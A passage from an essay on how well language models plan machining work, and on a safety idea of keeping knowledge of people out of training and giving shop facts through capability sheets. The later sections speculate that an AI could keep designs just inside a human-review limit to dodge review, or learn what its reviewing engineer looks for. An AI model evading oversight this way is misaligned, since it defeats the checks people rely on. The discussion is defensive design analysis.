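Of these errors, only the spot drill involves what a shop owns, and even there the sizes are standard. The models had learned from text full of facts about companies, but they failed on facts that hold in any workshop, not on a particular shop's prices, habits or machines.

Karvonen blames a lack of data, since machinists learn many details from a mentor and rarely write them down. His best example, which also has a mechanical explanation, is how to cut a slender rod. He would start with a bar four times as thick as the finished rod and cut it to its final diameter in a single deep pass, whereas textbooks advise light cuts on slender parts.

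The formula for how cutters bend shows why this works. A sideways force of 20 N moves the end of a brass rod 4.8 mm thick and 48 mm long by about 0.28 mm. If the rod is three diameters long, the length at which Karvonen says machinists start to take special care, the same force moves it by less than 0.01 mm. A bar four times as thick is 4⁴, or 256, times as stiff. In a single deep pass, the tool always pushes against metal that still has thick bar behind it. The deeper cut needs more force, but far less than 256 times as much. A student could work this out from the formula, although few would think to try it.

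One of Karvonen's criticisms looks weaker when checked the same way. Gemini suggested a tailstock, a support that presses on the free end of the rod, and Karvonen objects that the pressure could make the rod bow. For a straight rod of this size, clamped at one end and held in place at the other, the standard formula gives a buckling load of about 20,000 N, and the brass would yield before that. Even a rod twice as long would take more than 5,000 N to buckle. An off-centre push or a narrower section could still bend the rod, so Karvonen may be right in practice. His marking is based on only one part and one machinist's judgement.

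The models he tested date from early 2025 or before. In *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*, a mechanical engineer named Andy describes a later test that included Claude Opus 4.6. Andy gave the models drawings of two lathe parts and marked each plan against 30 to 50 checks of the tools, dimensions and order of operations. Some of the newer models' plans were workable, but no plan for the harder part worked from start to finish.

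The models usually put the operations in the right order and aimed for the middle of each tolerance. But they also left out steps they had performed correctly elsewhere, such as supporting the end of the part. Lapses like this are more likely to spoil a long plan. If a model gets each of 40 steps right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, only 30% of its plans will be free of mistakes. At 99%, the figure rises to 67%. In practice, one mistake often causes several others, so a small improvement in one skill could raise the scores a lot.

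FDM-Bench is a similar test for 3D printing, in which language models look for faults in the G-code for filament printers and answer users' questions. Anjum, Arshad and colleagues (2025) report in *Domain Specific Benchmarks for Evaluating Multimodal Large Language Models* that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were generally better at finding faults than two versions of Llama 3.1, a model anyone can download and run. The larger Llama did as well or better on the questions. All four models date from 2024, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

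### Supplying a shop's facts when the AI needs them

If a developer kept all knowledge of institutions out of an AI's training and instead gave it a capability sheet when it had a part to design, the AI would need to be able to use facts it first encountered in its instructions.

Andy's test suggests that language models can do this. He offered them a choice of metal bars, including one that was big enough for the part but left only 5 mm of extra length for holding the part and cutting it off. Every model rejected that bar every time. Bar length is the kind of fact a capability sheet contains, and the models accounted for it more reliably than they accounted for the need to support the part.

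Hoang, Gorsich and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models*, tested the idea on more questions. Their system extracts facts from handbooks, toolmakers' data sheets and notes in machine code, then gives the language model the few relevant to each question. On 155 questions about machining, this raised a small Llama model's accuracy on multiple-choice answers by 25 percentage points, matching GPT-4o, a much larger model. It also reduced the number of invented figures.

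Hoang and colleagues illustrate the problem with a language model that recommends an 8 mm drill for a ¼-20 thread. The error is clear without a table, because the screw is only 6.35 mm across and would drop straight through the hole. The right drill size is roughly the screw's diameter minus the thread's pitch, which at 20 threads to the inch is about 5.1 mm. The AI has to be given the name and pitch of the thread, but it could calculate the drill size.

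Models are less reliable when they are given a long document. In DesignQA, another test that Anjum and colleagues describe, models receive the rule book of a student racing-car competition and answer 1,449 questions about it, including some on whether a design complies. The rules come from an institution, and the models receive them as they would a capability sheet. GPT-4o generally did best, but every model had trouble finding the right rule and reading the engineering drawings. These models also date from 2024 or earlier.

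Another approach is to keep the shop's data in a separate program. *IM-Chat* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for injection moulders that looks up general advice in manuals and troubleshooting tables. It gets machine settings from a model that was trained on data from real moulding machines and accounts for temperature and humidity. Another factory could presumably replace that model with its own and keep the rest of the assistant.

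None of these experiments tests the other half of the plan, because Claude, GPT-4o and Llama had all learned from ordinary text about people and firms. Developers have tried to filter dangerous subjects, such as biological weapons, out of training data, but that experience applies only partly here, because weapons take up a small share of what people write and people and companies appear in nearly all of it. An AI's ability to pick up missing facts from its instructions is a risk when those facts are dangerous, since a user could supply them, but the plan needs that ability for the AI to use a capability sheet.

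Physics and shop policy also often appear on the same page. A filter that removed everything written by suppliers would delete BASF's measurements of how plastic flows along with the price lists. A filter that worked sentence by sentence would have to determine whether "keep holes under ten diameters deep" is there because chips pack in deeper holes or because the shop doesn't stock longer drills.

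Kumar and Garrabrant suggest training an AI in a computer-generated world, where it would be less likely to develop models of people than if it learned from human text and video. This may be practical for milling, since Karvonen says planning software can simulate most operations accurately. He adds that many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator.

### What a capability sheet gives away

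Most of a shop's capability sheet contains very little information about people. Knowing that the shop's longest 6 mm cutter reaches 30 mm, for example, won't help an AI deceive people.

Some limits describe how people check the work. For example, MISUMI's 30 mm limit for the steel pocket marks where human review begins, and an AI that knew this could avoid review by keeping every pocket just inside the limit. Kumar and Garrabrant worry about this kind of knowledge. On a capability sheet, the review limit would look the same as a limit set by the length of a cutter.

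An AI can learn more about a shop from its prices. In the quotation worked out earlier, the shop charged $226 for one part and $53 each for ten. The $173 difference is nine-tenths of the set-up charge, so an AI that saw only these two prices could work out that set-up costs the customer about $192. With a few more quotes, it could start to estimate the shop's hourly rate, and from that its wages or how busy it is.

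If a firm left prices, delivery times and review limits off the sheet, the AI could still design parts that the shop can make, but it could not judge which were worth making. For example, it could design the plastic bracket from the section on prices to be milled or moulded, but it could not choose between the two processes for an order of 800.

### Leaving the missing facts to an engineer

A simpler answer is to let a human engineer supply whatever the AI lacks. *Toward Knowledge-Guided AI for Inverse Design in Manufacturing* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2025) recommends something similar for reasons unrelated to safety. It proposes that experts set the objectives and the limits of the machines, material and tooling before an AI starts to search for a design, so that the AI doesn't waste effort on designs nobody could make.

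For a single part, the list might be short. An engineer could write "pockets no deeper than 30 mm, aluminium only, ten parts" without explaining why, and the AI would learn almost nothing about the shop. The engineer could also answer the question about the bracket by telling the AI to design for milling.

But the engineer has to know which facts matter. Lee, Moon and colleagues warn that a variable may seem unimportant in the available data but become important under different conditions. In Tata and Thornton's survey, designers rarely used even their own company's measurements, so an engineer in the design office may not know the limits either.

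An engineer's advice may also help the models less than an engineer's facts. Andy let the models review their own plans, with either no guidance or up to 20 lines of hints about common mistakes, and their scores did not improve. The same models had no trouble with the list of metal bars. George and colleagues had more success with Claude when they wrote their expertise into its instructions, but they also gave it programs to do the geometry.

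Having one engineer both write the limits and approve the design is also risky, because the AI can learn from the limits what that engineer tends to look for. A firm could avoid this by asking a second engineer, whom the AI knows nothing about, to review the design.
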